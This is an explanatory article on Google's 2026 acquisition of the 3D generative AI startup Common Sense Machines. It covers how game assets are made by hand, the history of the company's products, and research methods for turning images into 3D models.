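# Alphabet's acquisition of Common Sense Machines, a 3D generative AI startup

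## What Google bought, and how 3D models are made

In January 2026 Google bought Common Sense Machines (CSM), a startup of about a dozen people in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that built AI models for turning flat pictures into 3D objects. Its web product, Cube, used them to turn a sketch, an image or a written description into a textured 3D model suitable for a video game, according to Gunderson Dettmer (2026), the law firm that represented CSM and announced the sale on 27 January. Google did not disclose the price. The Decoder reported in *Google Deepmind goes on acquisition spree with three AI deals*, citing the technology news outlet The Information, that the team was joining Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory.

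Some reports name Google as the buyer and others name Alphabet. Google is the operating company that runs Search, YouTube, Android and a cloud business, and Alphabet is its publicly traded parent. In its annual report for 2025, *Form 10-K*, Alphabet describes itself as "a collection of businesses" of which Google is the largest. Alphabet also accounts for part of its advanced AI research at the parent level, outside Google's two segments, so the two companies are harder to separate in AI than in advertising.

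CSM's models produced 3D assets, which are digital objects with a shape and a surface appearance, for use in games, films or simulations. Games are the obvious market, since every crate, sword and villager in them is an asset. Retailers use assets to let shoppers turn a chair around on a screen, and augmented-reality apps show the same chair in a phone camera's view of the living room. Robotics researchers need them for the simulated rooms where they train robots. In *From Visual Synthesis to Interactive Worlds*, a survey of 3D generation, Wu, Lou and colleagues (2026) name the short supply of production-quality assets as a limit on those simulators. A chair used to train robots needs a weight and a solid boundary that stops the gripper from passing through it, while one in a shop's viewer only has to look right from every side.

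### A wooden chest, made by hand

A fantasy game might need a wooden treasure chest with iron straps and a lid that opens. An artist who makes it by hand goes through roughly seven stages. Artists often publish breakdowns of such props, and one of them, paco3dart's *Treasure Chest*, gives figures for a medieval chest used as a demonstration for students.

The work starts with a concept drawing, based on a brief, that settles the chest's proportions, materials and style. A folder of photographs usually accompanies it. Poly Haven's *Simple Prop Workflow*, an artist's account of making a wooden hammer, recommends collecting references for several variants of an object and combining elements from them. The drawing shows the chest from one side, so someone still has to decide how thick the boards are, what the back looks like and where the hinges go. Those decisions take either experience or a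 long time studying the photographs.

Modelling turns the drawing into a 3D shape. The artist first blocks out the chest in plain boxes to fix its size, then refines them into a **mesh**, a surface made of flat **polygons** joined at their edges. Most are triangles or quads (four-sided faces), and their corner points are called vertices. For fine detail, the artist sculpts the surface like clay in a program such as ZBrush, pressing in wood grain and raising nail heads. Smaller details need smaller polygons, so the count rises quickly, and paco3dart's sculpt had more than 40 million. The sculpting takes hours and requires planning, because a lid that will open, for instance, has to be a separate piece with an inside.

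A chest with 40 million polygons is too detailed for a game, because the game engine, the software that runs and draws the game, has to redraw the whole scene dozens of times a second. Intel's *Retopologizing VR and Game Assets Using Blender* points out that so much detail also makes the file very large. The sculpt therefore goes through retopology, which rebuilds the mesh in the same shape with fewer, cleaner polygons. The game version of paco3dart's chest has 2,544 triangles, fewer than one for every 15,000 polygons in the sculpt.

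**Topology** is how the polygons are arranged and connected, and it matters as much as their number. Artists lay quads in continuous rows that follow the form, because a surface bends neatly along such rows but creases unpredictably across a jumble of triangles. The engine later splits each quad into two triangles. Much of the artist's work is tracing over an existing model. In 80 Level's *How to Turn the Concept of a Coffin*, an artist describes redrawing a sculpted coffin section by section in the modelling program Maya, with few polygons on the flat areas and many along edges and curves. Although the coffin never moves, the artist kept the rows orderly so that it would shade cleanly. Programs can do retopology automatically, but Wu and colleagues note that the standard ones cannot guarantee that the rows will fall where a model has to bend.

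The chest now has a usable shape but no colour. The colour comes from flat images, so the artist needs a **UV map**, which flattens the 3D surface onto a 2D image and matches each spot on the chest to a spot on an image. (U and V name the image's axes because X, Y and Z already name the object's.) Making the map is like cutting a cardboard box along some of its edges and pressing it flat, except that the light mesh itself stays the same and gains a flat layout.

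Curved straps and iron rings are harder to unfold than a plain box. The artist has to place the cuts, or seams, where a break in the wood grain will not show, keep the pieces from stretching, and pack them tightly to waste little of the image. Repeated parts can share a patch, as the links of the coffin's chains did. Automatic tools exist for this work too, but developers at the Chinese technology company Tencent say in *Hunyuan3D Studio* (2025) that the conventional ones ignore what the parts of an object are and that a widely used one cuts surfaces into too many fragments. They were presenting their own replacement, though Wu and colleagues also treat UV mapping as labour-intensive.

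Texturing begins with baking, which transfers detail from the sculpt to the light mesh. Software compares the two and saves the difference as an image called a normal map. The engine uses this map to shade each point of the surface as if it were tilted, so a flat triangle catches the light as though the nail heads were still there. The artist then paints the model, usually in a program such as Substance Painter, to produce a **PBR texture** (for physically based rendering). This is a set of images that record the surface's colour, roughness and metallic quality so that it reacts correctly to light. On a chest, for example, they mark the iron straps as metallic, unlike the old oak, and the worn edges as smoother than the boards around them. The texture on paco3dart's chest measures 2,048 pixels. Its colour image must hold only colour, because a shadow painted into it would stay in place as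 the player walked around the chest with a torch.

CSM published some timings for these middle stages in *Production-grade Asset Workflows*, a set of tutorials on finishing models that began in Cube. The artist working on an axe spent 50 minutes redrawing quads over the mesh, half an hour on the UV map and an hour and a half on textures. The handwork took about six hours in all, after an hour or more in Cube. A stone sculpture took a little over two hours, including 25 minutes cleaning up seams. These are informal notes on single objects, but CSM was selling a time-saving tool and had no reason to exaggerate the work that remained.

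A chest that opens also needs a **rig**, a movable skeleton inside the textured mesh that lets an animator pose it. The chest needs only one bone, along the hinge, and every vertex of the lid follows it completely. Characters are far harder to rig because they have many bones, and each vertex near a joint has to follow several of them at once, in proportions that artists call skinning weights. Poor weights make a forearm pinch when it twists, which animators call the candy-wrapper effect. Bad topology also spoils the movement, because a mesh can bend only where it has edges.

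The last step is to export the chest to an engine such as Unity or Unreal. The artist packages the mesh with its textures and rig, then adds a simple invisible collision shape, a mass and some friction so that the engine can treat the chest as a physical object. The artist may also include coarser versions of the mesh for when the player is far away. Wu and colleagues count an asset as production-ready only if it works in an engine with no manual repair. A hole in the mesh or an overlap in the UV map from days earlier can make the asset fail that test and send the artist back several stages.

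Few people are equally good at all of this, and the software alone takes time to learn. paco3dart used ZBrush, Maya, Substance Painter and Marmoset Toolbag for the medieval chest. Rastogi, in *How To Model & Texture A Photorealistic Wooden Box*, used nearly the same software and finished in Unreal. 80 Level's *PBR Game Asset Tutorial* announces a four-hour, 15-part course on making one stylised treasure chest. The course is for students who already know the basics of modelling, sculpting, UV mapping and texturing.

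### Radiance fields, splats and diffusion

Meshes are awkward for neural networks to work with. An image is a regular grid of pixels, but two meshes of the same chest can have different numbers of vertices, connected in different ways. Much 3D research has therefore used other ways of storing a scene.

A neural radiance field, or **NeRF**, is a neural network that stores a scene as colour and density at each point in space. Researchers fit it to photographs taken from many angles. Given a position and a viewing direction, it then returns the colour and density at that point. To draw a picture, software follows a line of sight from each pixel and adds up the values the network returns along that line. This produces very realistic views but takes a lot of computing.

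**Gaussian splats** store a scene as many small, soft, coloured ellipsoids. A graphics chip can project these onto the screen and blend them in real time.

A game engine usually still needs a mesh. A chest stored as a NeRF or as splats has no faces to unfold into a UV map, no surface for a sword to strike and no separate lid for a bone to lift, even if it looks perfect from every angle. A NeRF's colours also generally include the light that fell on the original scene, so a chest photographed in a sunny garden would still look sunlit in a dungeon. Software can extract a mesh from either format, but an artist generally has to clean up the result through retopology before an engine can use it.

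Some researchers, however, have attached splats to the triangles of a face mesh so that they move with its expressions, though the movement still comes from the mesh. One such system, FlashAvatar, draws a head more than 300 times a second, according to Wu and colleagues. Several full-body versions need an add-on before an engine can display them.

NeRFs, splats and meshes are all formats, and a format does not supply a new chest. Many current generators get one from a **diffusion model**, which turns random noise into an image or a shape by removing the noise in steps. In training, software takes a real example and adds noise to it in stages, and the network learns to predict that noise. Training pushes down the average of

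$$\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c) \rVert^2$$

where $\epsilon$ is the noise, $x_t$ is the example after $t$ stages of noise, $c$ is an optional guide such as a photograph, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's prediction. To make a new chest, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of what it predicts to be noise at each step, with the photograph as its guide, until a chest remains.

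The method needs a great many examples, and there are comparatively few in 3D. Image models learn from billions of pictures, while Objaverse-XL, the largest collection of 3D objects that Wu and colleagues list, has 10.2 million, many with irregular topology or inconsistent UV maps. No large collection labels its meshes for the quality of their topology either, so a network has much better data for learning what a chest looks like than for learning how an artist would lay out its polygons.

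That imbalance shows in recent results. The system in *AssetGen* (2026) turns one picture into a textured mesh, with a UV map and baked detail, in about 30 seconds on high-end Nvidia chips. It has to guess what the picture hides, as the artist did with the back of the chest. Its meshes are light, but the software does not enforce clean topology, so a character that will be rigged may still need retopology.

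## 2020 to 2022: a company founded to build a learned simulator

Tejas Kulkarni and Max Kleiman-Weiner founded CSM in 2020. Both had earned doctorates at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) under the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum. Tenenbaum and colleagues had proposed that people reason about the physical world with a mental physics engine, much like the software that moves objects in a video game. The founders wanted to give machines a similar simulator, learned from pictures and video instead of built by hand.

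Kulkarni had a background in computer vision. He spent a summer at DeepMind in London as a student, according to a talk notice on Meetup, and later became a research scientist there, working on deep learning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). On his web page from those years, he wrote that he was "primarily interested in building a prototypical human mind". His research goal was to build algorithms that learn common-sense knowledge from raw sensations.

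Kleiman-Weiner studied social intelligence. His 2018 thesis and the papers around it model how people cooperate, learn moral rules and work out what others intend. Several use inverse planning, a method of inferring people's goals from their actions. He had also spent seven years as co-founder and chief scientist of Diffeo, a Cambridge AI company that Salesforce bought, according to his curriculum vitae, *Max Kleiman-Weiner*.

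Sources differ on the two founders' job titles. Hertz Foundation's *Max Kleiman-Weiner, PhD* lists Kleiman-Weiner as CSM's chief executive, while his CV lists him as chief scientist from 2020. AI User Conference's *Tejas Kulkarni*, a later speaker biography, lists Kulkarni as chief executive. They probably changed roles. Kleiman-Weiner became an assistant professor at the University of Washington in 2024 and kept his CSM title.

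### Inferring the scene behind a picture

Kulkarni's doctoral work took up an idea called inverse graphics. Graphics software takes a description of a scene's objects, materials and lights and calculates the picture a camera would take. Inverse graphics treats seeing as the reverse calculation, which finds the scene that would have produced a given picture. MIT News' *Graphics in reverse* traces the idea to the first decades of AI research, when Larry Roberts, then an MIT graduate student, was among those who argued for it.

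The backward calculation is much harder. A brown patch in a photograph might be brown wood in white light or pale wood in dim orange light, and a chair seen from the front might be a cardboard cut-out. Many scenes fit any one picture, so the software has to pick the most probable, which Bayes' rule expresses as

$$P(\text{scene} \mid \text{image}) \propto P(\text{image} \mid \text{scene}) \, P(\text{scene})$$

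The first factor on the right is how likely the scene would be to produce this image. The second is how likely such a scene is before the image is seen, which is lower for the cut-out than for a real chair because most things that look like chairs are chairs.

One way to use the rule is to guess a scene, draw it, compare the drawing with the photograph and guess again. *Picture* (Kulkarni, 2015) presented a programming language for this. A researcher writes a short program describing what a face or a body is like, and general-purpose search methods make and test the guesses, comparing outlines and other abstract features as well as pixels. The programs were under 50 lines long, and MIT News reported that the one for human poses made 50 to 80 per cent fewer errors than its predecessor. But someone still had to write the description, and the computer had to start its search again for every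 new image.

*Deep Convolutional Inverse Graphics Network* (Kulkarni, Whitney and colleagues, 2015), from the same year, describes a neural network that learned both directions from examples. Its first half, the encoder, reduces a greyscale picture of 150 by 150 pixels to 200 numbers, called the graphics code. The second half, the decoder, turns the code back into a picture. The published version labels the two halves "De-rendering" and "Renderer".

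The network trains by trying to reproduce the pictures it receives. For a picture $x$, the encoder gives each number in the code $z$ a central value and a spread. Training then pushes down

$$-\log P(x \mid z) + \mathrm{KL}\big(Q(z \mid x) \,\|\, P(z)\big)$$

The first term grows as the decoder's picture differs more from the original. The second measures how much the encoder's distribution of codes, $Q$, differs from a fixed bell-shaped distribution, $P(z)$. It keeps the codes close together, so a code between those of two known faces tends to produce a face too.

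The formula does not make the code readable, so an ordinary network can spread the angle of a head over dozens of numbers and mix it with the shape of the nose. Kulkarni and colleagues wanted one number for how far the head turned sideways, one for how far it tilted and one for the direction of the light. The remaining 197 numbers would hold everything about the face itself.

They did this by controlling what changed within each small batch of training pictures. One batch might show a single face under a single light, turned to different angles. The encoder produces a code for each picture, and the software then replaces every number except the first with its average over the batch, a step the paper calls clamping. The decoder has to redraw the different head positions from codes that differ only in the first number, so that number has to represent the angle. The correction for the decoder's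 mistakes goes back to the encoder through the same number. The software also pushes the other 199 numbers towards their averages, at a hundredth of full strength, which trains the encoder to keep them steady when the face turns.

Other batches varied only the tilt, only the light or only the face. Batches that varied the face were about ten times as common as each of the other kinds, because identity takes far more numbers to describe. The network never received the angles, but it needed pictures sorted so that only one thing changed at a time, which are much easier to make on a computer than to collect with a camera. The researchers generated about 12,000 batches of 20 faces from an existing 3D face model, so their method for recovering 3D structure from pictures depended on 3D data from the start.

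After training, changing the first number redrew a face from a new angle, and changing the third moved the light. The researchers ran the same test on an identical network trained without clamping, adjusting the number that varied most as heads turned. The results were visibly worse. In the clamped network, the angle number jumped as a face turned past the straight-ahead position.

Chairs were a harder test because they differ so much from one another. The researchers had 1,357 digital chairs and kept about 150 out of training. Given one picture of each unfamiliar chair, the network could turn some smoothly, while others jumped between a few fixed views. It drew arms on one chair that had none, because the original picture did not show whether it had any.

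The network's output was always another small grey picture. It had partly learned how a chair looks from behind, but it produced no mesh, so its chairs could not be used in a game. Kulkarni and colleagues suggested extending the method to moving scenes and to scenes where an unknown number of objects come and go. They thanked Kleiman-Weiner, among others, for comments, five years before he and Kulkarni founded CSM.

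### Backers and the real-to-sim plan

Glasswing Ventures, a venture capital firm, provided CSM's first funding. According to the firm's *Snowflake acquires TensorStax, marking Glasswing’s third consecutive portfolio exit*, it also gave the founders office space and introduced them to early customers.

*Virtual Machines with 3D Common Sense*, Common Sense Machines' website as it stood in 2025, lists Glasswing, Intel Capital, Toyota Ventures, a16z Speedrun, AI Grant, Tirta Ventures and Blindspot Ventures as backers, but gives no dates or amounts. Speedrun is a startup programme that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz launched in 2023, at first for games companies, so it must have joined after 2022.

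It also names ten individuals:

- Oriol Vinyals, Vlad Mnih and Dileep George, all researchers at DeepMind
- Emo Todorov, who created MuJoCo, a physics simulator that robotics researchers use widely
- Reid Hoffman, co-founder of LinkedIn
- Harry Shum, a former head of AI research at Microsoft
- Abhay Parasnis, Geordie Rose, Nicolas Berggruen and Arjun Bansal

The DeepMind names are notable now that Google owns CSM, but neither Alphabet nor any of its funds is on the list. George says in *Dileep George* that he joined DeepMind when Alphabet bought his robotics company, Vicarious, so he may have backed CSM before he worked there.

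Toyota Ventures, Toyota's investment arm, calls the platform CSM was building at this stage "Real-to-Sim" and says it makes 3D models of objects, environments and agents (people, robots or anything else that acts). The name reverses "sim-to-real", a common robotics term for training a robot in a simulator, where it can fail thousands of times without breaking anything, and then transferring what it has learned to a real machine. That training requires a simulated environment, which real-to-sim builds from recordings of a real one. An engineer might film a warehouse shelf, use software to turn the film into a simulated shelf, and let the robot practise on the copy before it touches the original.

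The middle step requires inverse graphics, since the software has to recover shapes and positions from images. The measurements also have to be accurate, because if the simulated shelf is two centimetres too low, the robot learns to reach for the wrong place.

### CommonSim-1

On 17 October 2022, Common Sense Machines (2022) presented CommonSim-1, a model it described as a "neural simulation engine". People would control it with pictures, text and movements instead of specialised 3D software, and robots could connect to it directly. CSM had trained it on public data, its own data and material from partners. The announcement was a preview with a sign-up form for early access, and it covered several rather different functions.

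One was video. The user supplies at least one frame, such as a photograph of a kitchen, and a series of movements, such as a camera going forward and turning left. The model then generates a 512-by-512-pixel video of the view along that path. This makes CommonSim-1 a **world model**, a model that predicts how an environment will look or change, often in response to actions. CSM said it could train the same design for a camera, a robot or a car, each with its own set of movements.

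A robot could use such a model to test an action in generated video before carrying it out, and CSM also proposed using the videos as training data. Both uses depend on accurate predictions, but anything outside the first frame is a guess, like the arms on the chair. A robot could hit a wall if it planned a route through a doorway that exists only in the video.

Another function turned video of real objects into 3D models. The user filmed an object and uploaded the video through a phone or web app, and CSM's servers converted it into a mesh in a standard file format or a NeRF. A video taken from all around an object shows its back, so the software has much less to fill in than it would from a single picture. Generating models from a single picture became the company's main business later, with Cube.

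CSM added a "Hybrid Renderer" that worked with the free 3D program Blender and could draw NeRFs and ordinary meshes in one scene. The meshes could supply the solid surfaces that NeRFs lack. The company said the combination gave fast, photorealistic scenes with physics, but it did not explain how the renderer handled contact between NeRFs and meshes. Users could also describe new surroundings for a captured object in text, and a text-to-image model would draw them.

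The function of most use to robotics was automatic labelling. A vision system learns to find a cereal box from thousands of pictures in which the box's place is marked, and people usually do the marking by hand. CommonSim-1 supplied three kinds of label along with its images:

- a bounding box, the rectangle around an object
- a mask, which marks exactly which pixels belong to it
- a 6-DOF pose, which gives its position in three numbers and its orientation in three more (DOF stands for degrees of freedom)

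A gripper needs the object's pose, which is also the hardest label for people to supply because nobody can read an exact distance and tilt off a photograph. Simulation software can supply both because it places the object itself.

CSM put its real-to-sim plan into practice and reported training a vision system, without human labelling or human-made 3D models, to detect objects, outline them and track their poses. It said it had tried such systems on objects from grocery stores, warehouses, factories, laboratories and medical theatres.

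The announcement included no benchmark figures showing how often the system found an object, how many centimetres its pose estimates were off, how it compared with a system trained on hand-labelled photographs, or how long a generated video could run before the scene stopped making sense. The examples suggest that CSM had working demonstrations, but a customer could not have judged from them whether a robot could rely on the output. CSM also did not publish the model's design, so it is unknown how much of Kulkarni's 2015 network remained in it.

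Games were part of these plans, but a smaller part than they later became. An early biography of Kleiman-Weiner, copied in Cypherhunter's *Max Kleiman-Weiner*, describes CSM as building a 3D world model for "human-level perception, prediction, and planning" and does not mention games. The CommonSim-1 announcement lists data for robotics and perception first among its uses, ahead of content for games, but Toyota Ventures' undated company profile, *Common Sense Machines*, lists product images and game assets before synthetic worlds for autonomous systems.

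The order of a list is weak evidence, but the features of CommonSim-1 support the same conclusion. It was designed with pose labels and a model of how a car moves in mind, and a game artist has little use for either. Its announcement did not mention topology, UV maps or rigging.

On 22 May 2023, Common Sense Machines advertised for a research scientist to work on combining NeRFs with diffusion models to generate high-quality 3D assets. The advertisement, *Research Scientist* (2023), still mentioned synthetic worlds for training robots, but it now gave the company's mission as turning images and text into "game-ready 3D worlds".

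## 2023 and 2024: turning one picture into a 3D model

On 27 June 2023, CSM announced a system that turned a single photograph, sketch or AI-generated image into a 3D model. CommonSim-1 had needed a video filmed around the object. CSM's *Any Image to 3D* (2023) lists gaming first among the system's uses, ahead of robotics, mixed reality, visual effects and online shopping. CSM released its web product, Cube, as a public beta late that year.

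CSM preferred to start from pictures rather than text because a picture keeps details of style that a written description loses. Concept artists already work from drawings, and anyone who would rather type can use an image generator to make the picture first. CSM called its system the first production system for turning a picture into a 3D model. That claim depends on the word "production", because researchers at Columbia University and the Toyota Research Institute had described a method for the same task, Zero-1-to-3, three months earlier.

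### Why one picture is not enough

A photograph records where a point appears but not how far away it is. In the simplest model, the pinhole camera, light passes through a tiny hole and lands on a flat image behind it. A point at a distance $X$ to the side of the camera's axis and $Z$ in front of the hole lands at

$$x = \frac{fX}{Z}$$

where $f$ is the distance from the hole to the image. If $f$ is 50 millimetres, a chest 1 metre wide and 2 metres away makes an image 25 millimetres wide. A chest 2 metres wide and 4 metres away makes an image of exactly the same width. Doubling both $X$ and $Z$ leaves $x$ unchanged, so an object twice as large and twice as far away gives the same picture.

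This hardly matters for a game, since an artist can rescale a finished chest in seconds. But a robot simulator needs the chest's true size, which a single picture does not contain. *Create Session*, a page in CSM's developer documentation, lists a setting that let business customers enter an object's width, height and depth.

The formula leaves more ambiguity when applied to each point separately. Any point on the chest can slide along its line of sight without moving in the picture, so a deep chest, a shallow one and a lopsided one can all produce the same image. The picture also doesn't show the back.

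Fabbaloo, a news site about 3D printing, ran into both problems in its August 2023 review, *Hands On with CSM's Image to 3D Service*. The reviewer made a picture of a toaster with an image generator and uploaded it. CSM's service produced images of the other sides, which the reviewer thought wrong but not unreasonable, and then a mesh. The mesh looked fair from the front and back, but from above, the sides were crooked and the body was stretched along the direction of the original view, the one direction in which the picture gave no measurement. The formula predicts errors in that direction, though this was only one toaster, tested in the service's first summer. Figurines came out better, and the reviewer suspected that CSM had tuned its training towards them.

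Software can only fill these gaps using what it has learned from other objects, such as that toasters tend to be box-shaped and that the left side of a chair tends to mirror the right. Kulkarni's 2015 network had learned such patterns for faces and chairs from pictures sorted in advance, but Cube had to handle whatever a customer uploaded.

### Cube's stages

According to CSM's documentation, after a user uploaded a picture, Cube needed the object cut out from its background. CSM advised users to mark the outline by hand, because leftover background could turn into stray material on the model.

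Cube then generated a "spin", a video of the object from a camera moving around it. This took about a minute, according to CSM's *Quick Primer on Image-to-3D*. According to an older version of the guide, *Quick Primer on Image-to-3d*, Cube made four spins and the user picked one. Offering a choice was practical because many 3D shapes can fit one picture. The person who drew the chest knows what its back should look like and can choose among four guesses much faster than they could model one.

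From the chosen spin, Cube built a rough preview mesh in about another minute. A user who disliked the proportions could stop there.

Refinement took far longer, up to 10 minutes for the fast version and up to 90 for the slow one. The fast version at first returned a mesh with no texture, but a later update to Cube, CSM's iPhone app, added texture. CSM recommended the slow version for furniture and objects with thin parts.

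From February 2024, users could also set how closely the refined model had to match the uploaded picture, which CSM called pixel alignment. Close alignment kept the model faithful to the picture but made its detail smoother and blander, while loose alignment gave sharper shapes and textures that might depart from the picture. An artist working from an approved character design would presumably choose close alignment, and someone looking for ideas would choose loose alignment.

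CSM later added a faster mode called Sculpt, probably after July 2024, since it does not appear in that month's settings. CSM described it as its fastest model and the one with the best and most consistent geometry, but gave no time in minutes. Plain Sculpt returned a shape without colour, and requesting textures made the geometry slightly less consistent. For better textures, CSM still pointed users to the 90-minute refinement. Sculpt users could also no longer choose among four spins. According to CSM's *Get 3D Preview Mesh*, that choice is available only for sessions that used an older fast model, "turbo".

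CSM eventually made shape and texture separate settings. According to CSM's *Create an Image-To-3D Session*, users can choose no texture, a "baked" texture or a PBR texture, though baked textures may contain shadows and highlights. Other developers were splitting the work similarly. *How to Spin an Object* (Kabra, Hudson and colleagues, 2024) describes image-to-3D models as increasingly relying on separate stages for geometry and texture.

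### Radiance fields and generated views

CSM revealed little about the models behind these stages and does not appear to have published the architecture of the fast model it released in February 2024. CSM's *Controllable 3D World Generation from Any Input* (2024) says this model combined "diffusion models, transformers, and neural radiance fields", and that CSM developed it from scratch and trained it on its own cluster of Nvidia H100 chips. Public papers from the same years describe several ways of combining these components and are the best available guide to how Cube may have worked.

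Most of these methods use a NeRF at some point, and the details of how software draws one explain many of their faults. Mildenhall, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020), in *NeRF*, sample each pixel's line of sight at a series of points, each with a colour $c_i$ and a density $\sigma_i$. The density and the gap $\delta_i$ to the next sample determine an opacity, $\alpha_i = 1 - e^{-\sigma_i \delta_i}$, which runs from 0 for clear air to 1 for something solid. The pixel's colour is then

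$$C = \sum_i w_i c_i, \qquad w_i = \alpha_i \prod_{j<i} (1 - \alpha_j)$$

Each weight $w_i$ is the sample's own opacity multiplied by the share of light that gets past everything in front of it.

Suppose a ray passes through three samples with opacities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. The first has a weight of 0.2 and leaves 0.8 for what lies behind it. The second blocks half of that, so its weight is 0.4, and 0.4 remains. The third blocks nine tenths of the remainder, so its weight is 0.36, and the last 0.04 goes to the background. The third sample is nearly solid, but it affects the pixel less than the second because it sits behind the other two.

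These calculations are smooth, so software can work out how a small change in any density would alter the pixel. To fit a NeRF to photographs, the software compares each drawn pixel with the real one and adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference. Density in the wrong place may match one photograph, but it will produce errors in others, so with enough views the fitting concentrates density on the real surfaces. One demonstration used 100 views of a drum kit.

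A Cube user supplied one view of an object. *Zero-1-to-3* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) showed how to generate the other views. The method starts from Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on billions of pictures. Those pictures include chairs from most angles, but the generator has no control for choosing an angle and tends to draw a chair from the front.

The researchers used 3D data to add that control. They took more than 800,000 digital objects from the Objaverse collection and rendered 12 views of each, for about 10 million images. In each training example, the network received one view and the camera's movement to a second view, which it had to produce. Training used the noise-prediction formula given earlier, with the first view and the camera's movement together as the guide $c$. It took a week on eight Nvidia A100 chips. The trained network worked on phone photographs and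 even on Impressionist paintings, and it generated a new view in two seconds.

Liu and colleagues also ran the generator repeatedly on the same picture and the same new viewpoint. The hidden sides came out different each time, and all were plausible. Cube gave users a similar choice among its four spins.

Turning the views into a full 3D shape took about 30 minutes. On scanned household objects, the shapes scored 0.51 for overlap with the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match. The best rival, OpenAI's Point-E, scored 0.29. In cluttered scenes, the method's score fell to 0.22. The method was a clear advance, but its shapes were still far from accurate enough for an engineer to take measurements from.

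### When the views disagree

Photographs of a real chest agree with one another because they all show the same chest, but generated views may not. *One-2-3-45* (2023) tested how much this matters by using Zero-1-to-3 to make 32 views of an object and passing them to two standard reconstruction methods. Both produced distorted shapes surrounded by "floaters", loose bits of material hanging in the air. The outlines in the generated views were mostly right, overlapping the true ones by more than 0.95 in most cases, but the details inside them did not quite match.

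A small mismatch between views can become a large dent in the 3D model. Software can triangulate the depth of a nail head by tracing a line to it from each of two cameras and finding where the lines cross. If the cameras are 10 degrees apart, the lines are almost parallel, so moving the nail head 1 millimetre sideways in one view shifts the crossing point by about $1/\sin 10^\circ$, or 5.8 millimetres. A mismatch too small to notice in the video leaves the nail head buried in the wood or standing well clear of it.

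Placing the cameras farther apart reduces the magnification. But *One-2-3-45* found that the generated views became less accurate as the camera moved farther from the original view. Widely separated cameras also capture less of the same surface.

A NeRF handles the same conflict differently. If three views put the edge of the lid at three heights, no solid edge can match them all, so the fitting process reduces the average error by spreading partly opaque material across all three heights. On screen, the edge looks a little soft.

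The damage appears when software converts the haze to a mesh, because a mesh cannot be 20 per cent solid. The usual conversion method, marching cubes, measures the density on a fine grid and places triangles wherever the density crosses a threshold. With the three samples above, a low threshold turns the faint first one into a solid lump, while a high threshold removes it along with any real hinge or strap that was just as faint. The artist then has to repair the lumps or the holes.

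The researchers dealt with this by training a reconstruction network to produce accurate renderings of the original object from flawed generated views. The network learned to resolve inconsistencies between the views instead of copying them into the shape. The researchers also generated the views in clusters of four close neighbours, because Zero-1-to-3 was most reliable over small changes in viewpoint. Turning a picture into a 3D model took 45 seconds.

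*CRM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cut the time to 10 seconds by generating only six views, one from each side plus the top and bottom. The researchers added slight noise to those images during training so the network would tolerate mismatches, and trained it to output a textured mesh directly, without the conversion from a NeRF.

A spin video may reduce the problem at its source, since a video generator makes its frames together and can keep them consistent. Stable Video 3D is the closest public match to Cube's sequence. *A 3D Model from One 2D Image* explains that the system generates a video of an orbit around the object, fits a NeRF to the frames and then improves the resulting mesh.

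### Fitting a shape or predicting it

Another family of methods can do without a set of generated views. Poole, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *DreamFusion*, begin with a line of text and a NeRF filled with random values. Their software draws the NeRF from a random camera position, adds noise to the drawing and asks an image generator to predict the noise, given the text. The correction to the NeRF's internal numbers, $\theta$, is the average of

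$$w(t)\,(\hat\epsilon - \epsilon)\,\frac{\partial x}{\partial \theta}$$

Here $x$ is the drawing, $\epsilon$ is the noise the software added and $\hat\epsilon$ is the generator's prediction of that noise. The factor $w(t)$ depends on the amount of noise, and the last term measures how each number in the NeRF affects the drawing. The difference between the two noises shows how to change the drawing to fit the text better, and the last term converts that into a change to the shape. The process then repeats from another angle.

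DreamFusion generated 3D objects without any 3D training data. Each object took 15,000 rounds of optimization, or about an hour and a half on four of Google's AI chips. Most of the DreamFusion team, including Ben Poole, worked at Google Research, so Google had its own method for generating 3D objects more than three years before it bought CSM.

Its weakness is that the image generator handles one view at a time, so every view can look like a good picture of a bulldog while the object has a face on each side. Researchers call this the Janus problem, after the two-faced Roman god. CSM was probably referring to it when its 2023 announcement listed extra heads among the typical errors of 3D generators. The process can also paint the entire subject onto a flat panel, because a flat image of a squirrel looks as good as a solid model from the right angle.

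Poole and colleagues countered the first fault by adding "front view", "side view" or "back view" to the text to match the camera angle. For the second, they left out the colour in some rounds, so that surface colour could not substitute for shape. One of their tests shows that judging 3D generators by their pictures can mislead. They scored each version by how well another AI model could match images of its objects to the right captions. When the images showed only surface colour, a version without these remedies scored highest, even though its bulldog had several heads.

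Liu and colleagues used a closely related procedure in their 30-minute reconstructions, with Zero-1-to-3 in place of the text-guided generator. Starting from the user's picture determines how the front looks, and controlling the viewing angle makes the front less likely to reappear at the back. *Magic3D* (2022) first fits a coarse shape, then extracts a textured mesh and improves it with a higher-resolution image generator.

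The fastest approach skips the repeated corrections. In *LRM*, Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer to turn a picture into a NeRF in a single pass. A transformer is the type of network behind chatbots, in which every element of the input can influence every other. An existing vision network first divides the picture into 1,024 patches and describes each one in numbers. The transformer uses these descriptions to fill in three flat grids that cross at right angles, like a floor plan, a front elevation and a side elevation. A small network then computes the colour and density at any point in space from the values at that point's position on all three grids. Each grid has 64 by 64 cells, so the model stores 12,288 cells instead of the 262,144 that a full cube would need.

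Training used about 730,000 digital objects and 220,000 videos of real ones, and took three days on 128 A100 chips. In each round, the network received one view of an object, and the software compared images rendered from the predicted NeRF with that view and three others. After training, producing a complete mesh took less than five seconds, including almost two for marching cubes.

The network gives one answer per picture, even for the parts the picture hides. If half of all toasters like this one had a black back and half had a white one, the guess with the lowest average squared error would be grey. Hong and colleagues suspected that such averaging caused the blurred textures on the hidden sides of their objects. A diffusion model would pick black or white, possibly wrongly, but the toaster would look finished.

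LRM also assumes that every picture comes from the same standard camera. If someone has cropped the photograph, the assumed $f$ in the pinhole formula is wrong and the shape comes out distorted, which may have happened to Fabbaloo's toaster.

LRM and Zero-1-to-3, like Cube, handled single objects on plain backgrounds. *SAM 3D* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a later model from Meta that works on ordinary cluttered photographs and recovers the shape, texture and position of each object, including partly hidden ones.

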